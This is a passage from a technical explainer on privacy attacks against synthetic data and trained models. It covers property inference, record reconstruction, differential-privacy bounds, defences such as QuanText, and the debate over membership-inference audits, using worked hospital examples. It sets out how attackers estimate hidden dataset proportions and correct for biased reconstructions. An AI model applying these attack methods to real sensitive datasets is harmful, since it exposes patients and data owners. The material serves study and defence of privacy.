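√(s(1 − s)/m) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between about 24% and 36%. The size of the full table hardly matters. Two hundred random rows from a table of a million would give nearly the same precision.

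The attacker uses only the hepatitis C field, so the rest of each row can be missing. The field itself can also contain errors. Suppose the attacker's method reports hepatitis C for 80% of the patients who have it and for 10% of those who don't. With a true share of 30%, it will report 0.8 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 31%. An attacker who knows the two rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

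The correction increases the standard error from about 3.3 points to 4.7, because it divides the sampling error by 0.7 as well.

With enough rows, even very poor guesses about individuals can produce a usable estimate for the whole dataset. If the method labelled 55% of infected patients and 45% of the others as having hepatitis C, nobody could trust its label for Mr Marsh. But with such labels for all 10,000 patients, the attacker could correct for the error rates and estimate the share who were infected, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the errors were independent.

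The attacker does need to know the error rates. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a ready-made gender classifier to estimate the share of men among artificial faces. The generators had learned from photographs of which 30% showed men, but the classifier put the share at 59% on average. The error came from the classifier, which also labelled 56% of the training photographs as men. An attacker with some labelled photographs of the same kind could have measured the classifier's error rates and corrected for them.

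### When the recovered rows are unusual

Recovering more rows reduces the standard error of an estimate but does not remove bias. Attacks often recover unusual people's records most easily, so patients with the trait being estimated may be over-represented among the recovered rows. For example, if 30% of patients are infected and their rows are three times as likely to be recovered as other patients' rows, about 56% of the recovered rows will belong to infected patients (3 × 0.3 / (3 × 0.3 + 0.7)).

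An attacker who knows about the factor of three can correct for it by giving each infected patient a weight of one third. To estimate the factor, the attacker can run the same kind of generator and the same attack on similar data whose true records are available, and check which records are reconstructed. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two datasets are similar.

Public totals can also help an attacker correct for a skewed sample. Suppose half of the 200 recovered patients are over 65, and 45% of the older half and 20% of the younger half have hepatitis C. The overall rate is then 32.5%. If only 40% of the hospital's patients are over 65, according to its annual report, the attacker can reweight the two groups and get 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. But if infected patients are easier to recover within each age group, the estimate will still be too high. Reweighting also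 can't account for people whom the release leaves out altogether, such as members of very small groups whose rows are deleted by cell suppression.

An attacker who has a whole synthetic table can often skip reconstruction and count the rows with the trait. Any bias in that count then comes mainly from the generator's inaccuracy.

### Why a low membership risk does not prevent it

Salem and colleagues prove that resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to property inference (their Theorem 6). Like their proof about reconstruction, this one uses an exact count. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its 1,000 patients have some trait, and an attacker wants to know whether the patients come from a population where 50% of people have it or one where 60% do.

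The expected counts are 500 and 600, each with a standard deviation of about 16. An attacker who answers "60%" whenever the count is above 550 is right 99.9% of the time, which is an advantage of about 0.999. By the method used earlier for 10,000 patients, an ordinary membership attacker's advantage is at most about 0.013, whichever population the patients came from.

Adding patients lowers the membership risk but raises the risk that an attacker can infer proportions in the whole dataset. With 1,000 patients, an attacker trying to tell a 50% share from a 51% share would be right only 62% of the time. With 100,000, the attacker would be right 99.9% of the time, while the membership advantage would be about 0.001.

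Theorem 11 in the same paper extends the result to differential privacy. The hospital now adds random noise to the count, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 9.7 patients. The noise and the natural variation together have a standard deviation of about 18, so an attacker using the same threshold of 550 is right 99.7% of the time. At this setting, no attacker in the differential-privacy distinguishing game can have an advantage above about 0.245.

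A smaller ε helps only in small datasets. At ε = 0.1, σ is 48 patients, and the attacker is right 84% of the time. But the noise does not grow with the number of patients, so with 10,000 patients and the same ε, the attacker would almost always be right. To limit the property attacker's advantage to 0.1 with 1,000 patients, the hospital would need noise with a standard deviation of about 400, which would make the count useless.

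Salem and colleagues credit Ateniese and co-workers with first noticing the problem. The Ateniese group's differentially private classifier of network traffic revealed whether its training data included visits to Google's website, although the evidence was a visual comparison of only two models. Suri and co-workers later found that the risk remained high for neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

Conversely, a release can reveal who is in a dataset without revealing a given property of the whole dataset. For example, a hospital could publish every patient's row with the hepatitis C column removed. If the remaining columns were unrelated to infection, nobody could infer the infection rate from them, but anyone could see who had been a patient.

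A badly designed membership test can also measure property inference. Suppose an auditor takes the members from one hospital and the non-members from another. An attacker can then score well by working out which hospital's patients the release describes and checking whether the candidate resembles them. Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage in such a test is at most the best advantage in an ordinary membership test plus the best advantage in telling the populations apart.

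### What attackers have inferred

Zhou and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. For each of five tasks, they trained 40 GANs on data in which between 30% and 70% of records had a chosen trait. The attacker used a classifier to label 20,000 generated samples and counted how many had the trait.

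The average error was 2.4 percentage points for the share of men in celebrity photographs and 2.9 points for the share of high earners in US census data. It was 9.7 points for the share of young people in a set of faces, because the age classifier was right only about 80% of the time. The attack needs far fewer samples than were used for these averages. For one set of generators trained on equal numbers of men and women, the error fell to 3.7 points once the attacker had 1,024 pictures. With errors of this size, an attacker could tell 30% from 50% but could not reliably tell 4% from 6%, which matters because most traits that a hospital would want to hide are rare.

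*PriSampler* (2023) applies the same counting method to diffusion models, and the attacker does not need to know which one the holder used.

A generator can reveal accurate averages for its training data even when individual records are hard to recover. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generators of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. To reconstruct training graphs, they paired up similar generated graphs and kept the links that each pair shared. On QM9, a collection of molecules, this recovered only 5% or 6% of the training graphs exactly. Yet 1,000 generated graphs were enough to estimate the average number of links per point to within 1% to 8% of the true value, depending on the generator. Across all six datasets, the error ranged from 0.1% to 13%. However, these generators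 did not resist membership inference, since the best attack on each had an AUC of at least 0.76.

Shared text can reveal the proportion of records with a given trait in the same way. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) studied this using 3,000 tweets on political topics and sets of 600 conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker asked a language model whether each text had a trait, such as a mention of childbirth or a negative tone, and counted the answers. The error in the estimated proportion was close to zero when the holder released the original texts or a random half of them. Two differentially private methods of generating replacement texts gave little more protection, and the error barely changed as ε fell from 4 to 1.

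Relationships between fields can also be secret, such as how strongly the length of a hospital stay depends on age. *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye, 2021) showed on three tabular datasets that trained models leak the correlations between their input variables. Limiting the number or precision of the attacker's queries did not prevent the leak, and neither did differential privacy. The problem is more direct with a synthetic table, because any recipient can calculate the correlations.

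Facts about the whole dataset can then help an attacker target individuals. Creţu and colleagues used the leaked correlations to improve attribute inference. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues inferred how common each attribute value was in an image classifier's training data, then used those estimates to build a balanced training set for an attribute inference attack. The attack's accuracy rose from 50% to 89% in one experiment.

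Zhou and colleagues did something similar for membership inference. They adjusted their attack to use the fact that 30% of the training photographs showed men. The attack then rated women as more likely to be members, and its AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This should help only if the non-members have a different mix of men and women, so part of the gain probably comes from telling two populations apart.

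### Traits that few records have

Sometimes the sensitive fact is whether a trait occurs in the dataset at all, such as whether a hospital has treated anyone with a certain rare disease. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios et al., 2025) describes this as property inference in which one of the two possible shares of records with the trait is zero.

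Faulty reconstructions are much less useful here. If the attacker's method wrongly reports the disease in 1% of healthy patients, 200 recovered rows will contain about two false cases even if none of the hospital's patients has ever had it. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, 200 random rows have only an 18% chance of including a true case.

Differential privacy offers some protection here because the secret depends on few records. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. At ε = 0.1, an attacker trying to detect whether five particular patients' records are present has an advantage of at most 0.245, but the limit rises to 0.99 for a group of 50.

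Abascal and colleagues tested a related attack on models that several parties train together. Part of such a model turns each input into a list of numbers, and the lists for inputs on the same topic tend to depend on one another if the topic was in the training data. An attacker with none of the original examples could therefore submit new examples of a topic and infer whether the model had been trained on that topic. Attackers who had the original examples were considerably more successful.

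### Who is harmed

The composition of a company's dataset can be a trade secret. Zhou and colleagues point out that good training data is expensive to collect, so its composition is part of what the owner paid for. Wang, Huang and colleagues give the example of biomedical firms, whose molecule or protein datasets may contain proprietary research. A competitor who learned the typical structure of those molecules might guess what kind of drug the firm was developing.

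A hospital may want to keep its case mix (the proportions of patients with different conditions) private. An insurer could use these figures when negotiating prices, and a rival hospital could use them to decide which services to offer.

For a small group, a dataset-level fact can come close to a fact about each member. If an attacker reconstructs the records of ten patients from one community and nine have hepatitis C, an employer may assume that anyone from that community has it. The 90% estimate may also be badly wrong. Even if the ten records were a random sample, the standard error would be about 15 points if the true share of patients with hepatitis C were 60%, and attacks rarely recover a random sample.

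### Which statistics the holder meant to share

It may seem odd to call an accurate statistic a leak, since researchers request data to learn its statistics. A hospital that publishes a synthetic table for hepatitis C research should expect people to use it to estimate how common the disease is. Differential privacy is not meant to hide such statistics either.

An owner may intend to share some statistics and withhold others. Zhou and colleagues define property inference as learning facts that the owner did not intend to share and that are unrelated to the model's purpose. Suppose a hospital gives a company conversations between patients and doctors to build transcription software. The company needs realistic speech, but it doesn't need to know what share of the hospital's patients have a mental disorder.

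This reply is convincing when the holder can name the secret in advance and the recipient can do the work without it. It is much weaker for a table meant for general research, because nobody knows which statistics future users will need. The public can also have an interest in facts the owner would rather hide. Zhou and colleagues and Salem and colleagues note that an auditor could use property inference to check whether training data under-represents some groups. A defence that hides the proportions from competitors would also prevent that check.

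### Hiding a chosen share

Ordinary privacy noise hides a share poorly because its many independent errors largely cancel out. If a hospital flips each patient's hepatitis C status with 20% probability, a true share of 12% appears as 27.2%. Anyone who knows the 20% can recover the 12% with the earlier formula. To hide the share, the holder has to shift the whole table in a way the recipient can't reverse, for example by publishing a synthetic table in which 10% of patients are infected whatever the real figure is.

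Zhou and colleagues suggest adding extra records to the training data to change its proportions, or releasing only a selection of the generated samples. They tried the first method on a GAN that produces handwritten digits. The similarity between the real mix of digits and the mix the attacker inferred fell from 0.99 to 0.88, where 1 means identical proportions. They warn that the extra records can make the generator worse.

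Changing one field is often not enough to hide how common a value is. Wang, Lin and Fanti make this objection to *PriSampler*, which alters the chosen share in generated images but leaves clues in related attributes. For example, suppose half of infected patients stay in hospital for more than a week, compared with 10% of other patients. If the hospital alters only the infection column, the share of long stays is still 10% + 40% × s, where s is the true infection rate. That is 14.8% if s is 12%, and 11.6% if s is 4%. An attacker who knows the 50% and 10% rates from medical research can solve for s. Deleting every infected patient may not work either, because the ages of the remaining patients can suggest how common the disease is.

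*QuanText* therefore alters the related attributes as well. The holder first lists the attributes that matter, such as the topic, stance and sentiment of a tweet. The method then works as follows:

1. Use a similar public dataset to model how the attributes depend on one another.
2. For each part of the model, draw up γ possible distributions.
3. Find the k distributions closest to the private data, and pick one of them at random.
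4. Give every private text a new combination of attributes, so that the whole set follows the chosen distributions with as few changes as possible.
5. Have a language model rewrite each text to fit its new attributes, reusing relevant phrases from the original.

A lower ratio γ/k gives more protection because the random choice depends less on the private data. In the tests on tweets, lowering it from 12 to 2 raised the attacker's average error from about 1 percentage point to about 10. It also reduced a combined score for how closely the released texts resembled the originals from 0.85 to 0.77. At ratios of 8 or below, *QuanText* beat both differentially private methods on protection and on this score.

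The release also has a formal guarantee, but it is weak for the tweets. Under ideal conditions, the release multiplies an attacker's chance of naming the exact share by at most (γ/k)^(1+q), where q grows with the number of related attributes. The medical conversations had one attribute and q = 0, so at the strongest setting, γ/k = 2, the chance could at most double. For the tweets, q is 10 because stance and sentiment each depend on a topic with five possible values, so the same setting gives a factor of 2^11, or 2,048. An attacker who initially thought every count from 0 to 3,000 equally likely could then name the correct one up to 68% of the time. When γ/k is 3, the formula places no limit on this attacker's chance.

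The ideal conditions are that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that writing style is independent of content. Wang, Lin and Fanti allow for some dependence by adding a factor to the limit, but they have no good way to estimate that factor in practice. Their experiments used only the simple counting attack, so an attacker who used the list of possible distributions might do better.

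Wang, Huang and colleagues protect graphs by adding or removing the links that matter least. In one dataset, this made all their attacks less successful. At settings that made the reconstruction and membership attacks ineffective, models trained to classify that dataset's graphs lost less than 0.05 in AUC. An attacker who knew how many links the holder had changed might still correct the average for some of the changes.

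Hiding the share of tweets on a topic from attackers also hides it from honest users. If the share about abortion is off by 10 points in the released tweets, a political scientist studying them gets the same error as an attacker. Some individual tweets are also false, because *QuanText* may turn a favourable tweet about climate change into a hostile one. That may be acceptable to a company that needs realistic text to train software, but it would ruin the data for anyone studying what people actually said.

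## Guarantees and audits that cover reconstruction

*QuanText* hides one chosen fact about a dataset. Differential privacy leaves such facts exposed but limits what a release can reveal about any single record, so most proofs that a release resists reconstruction rely on it.

### How epsilon limits a distinguishing attacker

Suppose an attacker in the distinguishing game has to say whether Mr Marsh's real row or an altered copy completed the data. Let TPR be the probability of answering "real" when the real row went in, and FPR the probability of answering "real" when the altered row did. Differential privacy covers every set of releases, including the set that leads this attacker to answer "real", so

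TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

It also covers the releases that lead the attacker to answer "altered", with the two datasets swapped:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Adding the two lines and writing A for the advantage, TPR − FPR, gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε(1 − A) + 2δ, which rearranges to

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

This is the limit introduced earlier, which Humphries and co-workers proved in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020). When δ = 0, the attacker's answers are right at most 52.5% of the time for ε = 0.1, 73.1% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. An older limit, in *That which we call private* (2019), is based on only the first inequality and allows an advantage of 0.63 at ε = 1.

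According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), some procedures reach the newer limit, so no tighter limit can hold for all procedures. But an attacker can reach the newer limit only with a high false-positive rate, 27% at ε = 1. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) therefore sets a separate limit for each false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and 15% if ε is 5.

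### Limits on rebuilding a record

The earlier formula γ ≤ κ + p converts a limit p on the distinguishing advantage into a limit on reconstruction, but that limit is much looser than the guarantee supports. At ε = 1, it only caps the attacker's success rate at 46% for a record the attacker would otherwise guess with probability one in a million.

Balle and colleagues prove a much better limit. Suppose the hospital swaps Mr Marsh's row for a dummy before making the release. The release then contains nothing about his row that the attacker didn't already know, so the attacker rebuilds it with probability at most κ, the baseline. Undoing the swap changes one record, which can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With δ = 0, this gives

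γ ≤ e^ε · κ.

At ε = 1, the attacker now succeeds at most 2.7 times in a million.

This formula sets no limit once e^ε · κ passes 1. Marika Swanberg and co-workers avoid the problem in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* by working with odds. The release can multiply the odds that a guess is right by at most e^ε, which means that

γ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ).

With two equally likely candidates, κ is 1/2 and the formula gives 73.1% at ε = 1, the same as in the distinguishing game. For a one-in-a-million baseline and δ = 0, the limits are:

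| ε | Distinguishing advantage | Reconstruction, from e^ε · κ | Reconstruction, from the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 0.987 | 148 in a million | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 0.999998 | No limit | 55% |

At ε = 5, an attacker might win the distinguishing game almost every time and still have almost no chance of rebuilding this record.

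The odds formula also covers an attacker who targets everyone at once. Suppose the attacker makes one guess for each of 10,000 patients, whose records are independent and equally hard to guess. The average number of correct guesses is at most 0.03 at ε = 1, 1.5 at ε = 5 and 216 at ε = 10. If δ is above zero, the limit on the chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses rises by nδ. For the ten records published at random, nδ is 10, so the limit is above 1 and gives no guarantee, which is correct because those records are exposed. Zhao and colleagues note that the failures δ permits can mainly affect rare and minority records.

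### One limit for three attacks

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) derive a single limit for all three risks named in the title of their paper, *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. They count re-identification as successful when the attacker produces a description that fits the target and no other record. Such a description is necessary but not sufficient for naming someone.

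Their limit uses the procedure's whole trade-off curve instead of one pair of ε and δ. For each false-positive rate α, the curve f(α) gives the lowest share of members that any strong membership attacker could miss. The success of each of the three attacks is then at most

1 − f(κ).

An attacker with a one-in-a-million baseline can do no better than the best strong membership attack with a false-positive rate of one in a million. If the holder knows only ε and δ, the limit for a small baseline κ is e^ε · κ + δ. With the same one-in-a-million baseline, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is about 12.7 in a million, 10 of which come from δ.

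The full curve makes a large difference for the 2020 US census. The state-level release has ε = 10.6 with δ = 10^(−10), and by the standard calculation an attacker could improve on the baseline by more than 99 percentage points. The method of Balle and colleagues reduces this to 73 points and the new method to 52, at the baseline least favourable to the bureau. In a test on a language model that classifies film reviews, the more exact calculation let Kulynych and colleagues add less noise for the same limit on risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

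They also calculate that someone trying to infer from the census release whether a person has a disease that affects one in 10,000 people would gain less than 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. The gain would be small for any release, because always guessing "no" is right 99.99% of the time. Even a release that listed every patient would improve accuracy by only 0.01 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn separately that a holder can make a release look safer by choosing a baseline that is too low, and this example shows that a very high baseline can also mislead.

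### What a large epsilon leaves exposed

A large ε gives very little protection when the attacker needs only one bit. In the hospital's list of names and hepatitis C statuses, randomised response at ε = ln 9 (about 2.2) leaves 90% of the statuses unchanged. If each patient were equally likely to be infected or uninfected, an attacker who believed the list would be correct for 9,000 of the 10,000 named patients, which is the highest accuracy the odds formula allows.

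The same list reveals less about a rare condition. If 4% of patients are infected, the odds that Mr Marsh is one of them are 1 to 24 before the list is published. A published "yes" multiplies those odds by nine, to 9 to 24, or a 27% chance. He can still plausibly deny being infected, although an insurer might disregard his denial.

Protection against reconstruction also depends on how much of the row ε covers. Suppose a row has 64 yes-or-no fields, each as likely to be yes as no. If the hospital applies randomised response with ε = ln 9 to each field separately, an attacker gets about 58 fields right, and the guarantee for the whole row is a nearly meaningless ε = 141. If ε = ln 9 covers the whole row and is split evenly among the fields, the attacker gets between 32 and 33 right on average, barely better than guessing.

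A large ε can still give real protection if the attacker knows very little. Balle and colleagues consider a target of d numbers, where the attacker knows only a limit on their overall size. If a guess counts as successful when its error is at most half that limit, the baseline is 2^(−d). For d = 100, even ε = 50 leaves the attacker with a chance of about four in a billion. Photographs contain far more than 100 numbers, but an attacker who knows the target is a face can rule out nearly all combinations of pixels, so the true baseline is much higher than 2^(−d) and hard to estimate.

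Swanberg and co-workers note that published reconstruction attacks have failed against models trained with ε values from 100 to a billion. They treat this as weak evidence, because a better attack could succeed. The levelling-off that Golob and colleagues measured near ε = 10 likewise depends on the generators they tested.

### Row, person or household

A per-row guarantee may be much weaker for a person who has several rows. If Mr Marsh has been in hospital five times and each stay has its own row, ε = 1 per row gives him only ε = 5. The limit on an attacker's advantage in telling whether his stays are in the data rises from 0.46 to 0.987. Ponomareva and colleagues call the protected unit "paramount" for understanding a guarantee. They also recommend limiting how much each person contributes, for example by keeping at most two stays per patient, though the release then describes frequent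 patients less accurately.

Households raise the same problem even when each person has only one row. If four members of a family caught the same infection, their rows together reveal more about it than any single row. The odds formula for many targets doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent records. For text collected from the internet, Kulynych and colleagues consider it often infeasible to guarantee protection for each person, since one person's details can appear in many documents. A guarantee for each document is more practical but weaker.

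A holder should also state what "differ in one record" means. Some guarantees cover adding or removing a record, but the games here replace one record with another. Replacement takes one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing a record can mean ε = 2 for replacing one. The limit on the distinguishing advantage then rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

### What an audit can establish

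Many releases have no formal guarantee, and a programming error can invalidate a guarantee that does exist. An audit can prove that a release leaks but can't rule out leakage. Suppose a hospital claims ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attack reliably identifies 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The claim allows an attack to identify at most 2.7% of members at that rate, so it is false, and the true ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If the attack had identified only 1% of members, the claim might still have been false.

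Membership tests at low false-positive rates are more relevant to reconstruction than average scores are, because the limit 1 − f(κ) depends on how well a test can perform when its false-positive rate equals the baseline κ. But low rates are hard to measure. An auditor who sees no false positives among 3,000 non-members can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million non-members.

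An auditor can test reconstruction directly by planting made-up records in the original data and trying to recover them from the release. Because the auditor chose the records at random, the auditor knows how often a blind guess would succeed. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, objects that random records tend to be outliers. Their membership is easier to detect than that of ordinary records, so the release looks less private than it is.

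Audits that plant random records can overstate how well a release resists reconstruction, because real secrets are often easier to guess than random ones. Swanberg and co-workers calculated the ε needed to keep an attacker's advantage at or below 0.05 for different secrets in a language model's training text. An ε of 17.8 is enough for a random nine-digit number, but the most guessable name in a set of company emails needs a stricter 2.37, and the most popular nine-digit password needs 0.25. An auditor should therefore plant realistic secrets as well as random ones, and compare the results with what someone could guess without the release.

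The attack used on planted records may also be too weak. When Swanberg and co-workers tried to recover 100 planted secrets from a small language model trained at ε = 10, their attack did much worse than the best possible attack on a simplified version of the problem. One likely reason is that the attacker saw only the finished model, which may have lost secrets it memorised early in training.

An auditor can also measure the memorization gap by running the same attack on people held out of the original data. If the attack is right about 70% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,000 people from the original data and 1,000 held out to measure the gap to within 4 percentage points, and about 16,000 of each to measure it to within 1 point.

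The auditor should also break the results down by person, or at least by how unusual people are, though these finer results can be unstable. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues retrained their models several times in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* and found that, at very low false-positive rates, the attack flagged quite different people each time. Rankings of people by risk were more stable, though a single run could not reliably identify the few at greatest risk.

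A generator may memorise different people each time it runs, so a holder can't make a release safe by deleting the people flagged in one run and then generating a new version. People flagged in one run but not in another may still have been exposed in the first. The holder publishes the output of only one run, so the auditor needs to test that output.

### The case against membership tests

Some researchers think membership tests deserve much less weight. In a 2026 review, Jebreel and colleagues examined 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They checked whether each attack worked on accurate models that were not overfitted, was reliable, and required a reasonable amount of computation. No attack met all of these conditions.

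Of the 37 combinations with enough information to check, 27 used models that were over ten percentage points more accurate on their training data than on new data. Such overfitting, which a company would try to avoid, makes membership easy to detect. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation, often because they involved training many extra models.

Jebreel and colleagues call a combination reliable if at least 95% of the flagged records are members when one candidate in ten is a member. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met that standard. Most studies make half the candidates members, which makes the attack look more reliable. One attack on a set of small pictures identified 7.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When half the candidates were members, 98.7% of the flagged pictures were members. That share drops to 89% when one candidate in ten is a member, and would drop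 to 42% with one in a hundred.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues support this criticism with new experiments on LiRA, a shadow-modelling attack that many researchers consider the strongest membership attack. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models, but used standard methods to prevent overfitting and made the attacker set the threshold without knowing the target model's members. When at most one candidate in ten was a member, the share of flagged records that were members often fell well below the near-perfect levels found under the usual test conditions.

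Domingo-Ferrer raises a more basic objection. Suppose Alice finds that a record with her neighbour Neil's age, sex and postcode was in the data. If the data covers only some of the population, the record may belong to someone else who shares those details, so Neil can deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knew he was in it. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone in the data who shares those details has a similar income.

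### Why auditors still use them

The point about the share of members is sound, and auditors should report results for realistic shares. The deniability argument is weaker. It works for common combinations of details, but not for someone like the only person in a dataset born in "Holland-Netherlands" if the attacker also knows that few people outside the data fit that description. It also sets a high standard for harm, since an employer or insurer may act on a suspicion when only 80% sure.

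Some of the conditions in the review make more sense for attackers than for auditors. An auditor has the original data and often has enough computing power to train hundreds of generators, at least for tabular data. An auditor also shouldn't exclude overfitted models, because part of the job is to detect them before publication. The review covers only classifiers, and Jebreel and colleagues leave generative models for future work. They acknowledge that such models have memorised and leaked training data, so their conclusion doesn't directly apply to synthetic datasets.

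Membership tests are most useful as a sensitive warning. If a test identifies members at a very low false-positive rate, the release depends measurably on individual records, and the holder should find out what else it reveals about them. Such a test can succeed even when records cannot be reconstructed, as with the XOR release. Levi and Dagan prove that such a test leads to reconstruction when the attacker can design the population, but not in general.

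The sceptics' recommendations are closer to this view than one would expect from their criticism, since Jebreel and colleagues want researchers to measure re-identification, attribute disclosure and reconstruction directly. Their advice on protection is less convincing. They suggest releasing or training on only a sample of the data, so that nobody can be sure who is in it. Sampling protects the people left out, but by itself it would permit publishing ten complete records.

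Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that attackers can reconstruct much, because trying every possible value of a record with 64 bits of information is as hard as guessing a cryptographic key. That is true of blind search, but the census attack solved equations and *ReconSyn* corrected one field at a time, so neither had to try every possible record.

### Privacy as a claim to test

Zhao and colleagues propose a "Minimum Privacy Claim Standard" for research that uses synthetic data. Researchers would first say whether they use the data only to reduce risk or also as evidence of privacy. If they use it as evidence of privacy, they would have to name the threat, state which risks the claim leaves out, and provide at least one kind of evidence, such as a guarantee with its ε or the results of an attack.

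The hospital might claim, "An attacker who has the synthetic table and its quality scores, and knows a patient's age, sex and postcode, can infer whether the patient has hepatitis C at most two percentage points more accurately for patients in our data than for similar patients outside it. We tested this with four attacks on 16,000 patients in each group. The claim does not cover the overall infection rate or attackers who have our earlier releases." Another researcher could try to disprove this by finding a better attack.

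Some data holders will object that such testing is impractical when they only want to give software developers something safer than real records. Zhao and colleagues accept that use, provided that the holder doesn't present the synthetic data as proof of privacy. They also argue that finding no leak isn't enough to establish privacy, because it leaves out how much uncertainty remains.

The standard may be too easy to meet. A hospital could meet it by naming reconstruction as the threat and citing a guarantee of ε = 10 as evidence. That guarantee would limit an attacker to a 2.2% chance of reconstructing a record they initially had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing, but the limit would be 99.995% for a diagnosis that was initially as likely as not. The claim therefore also needs to state the baseline chance of guessing correctly and the protected unit.
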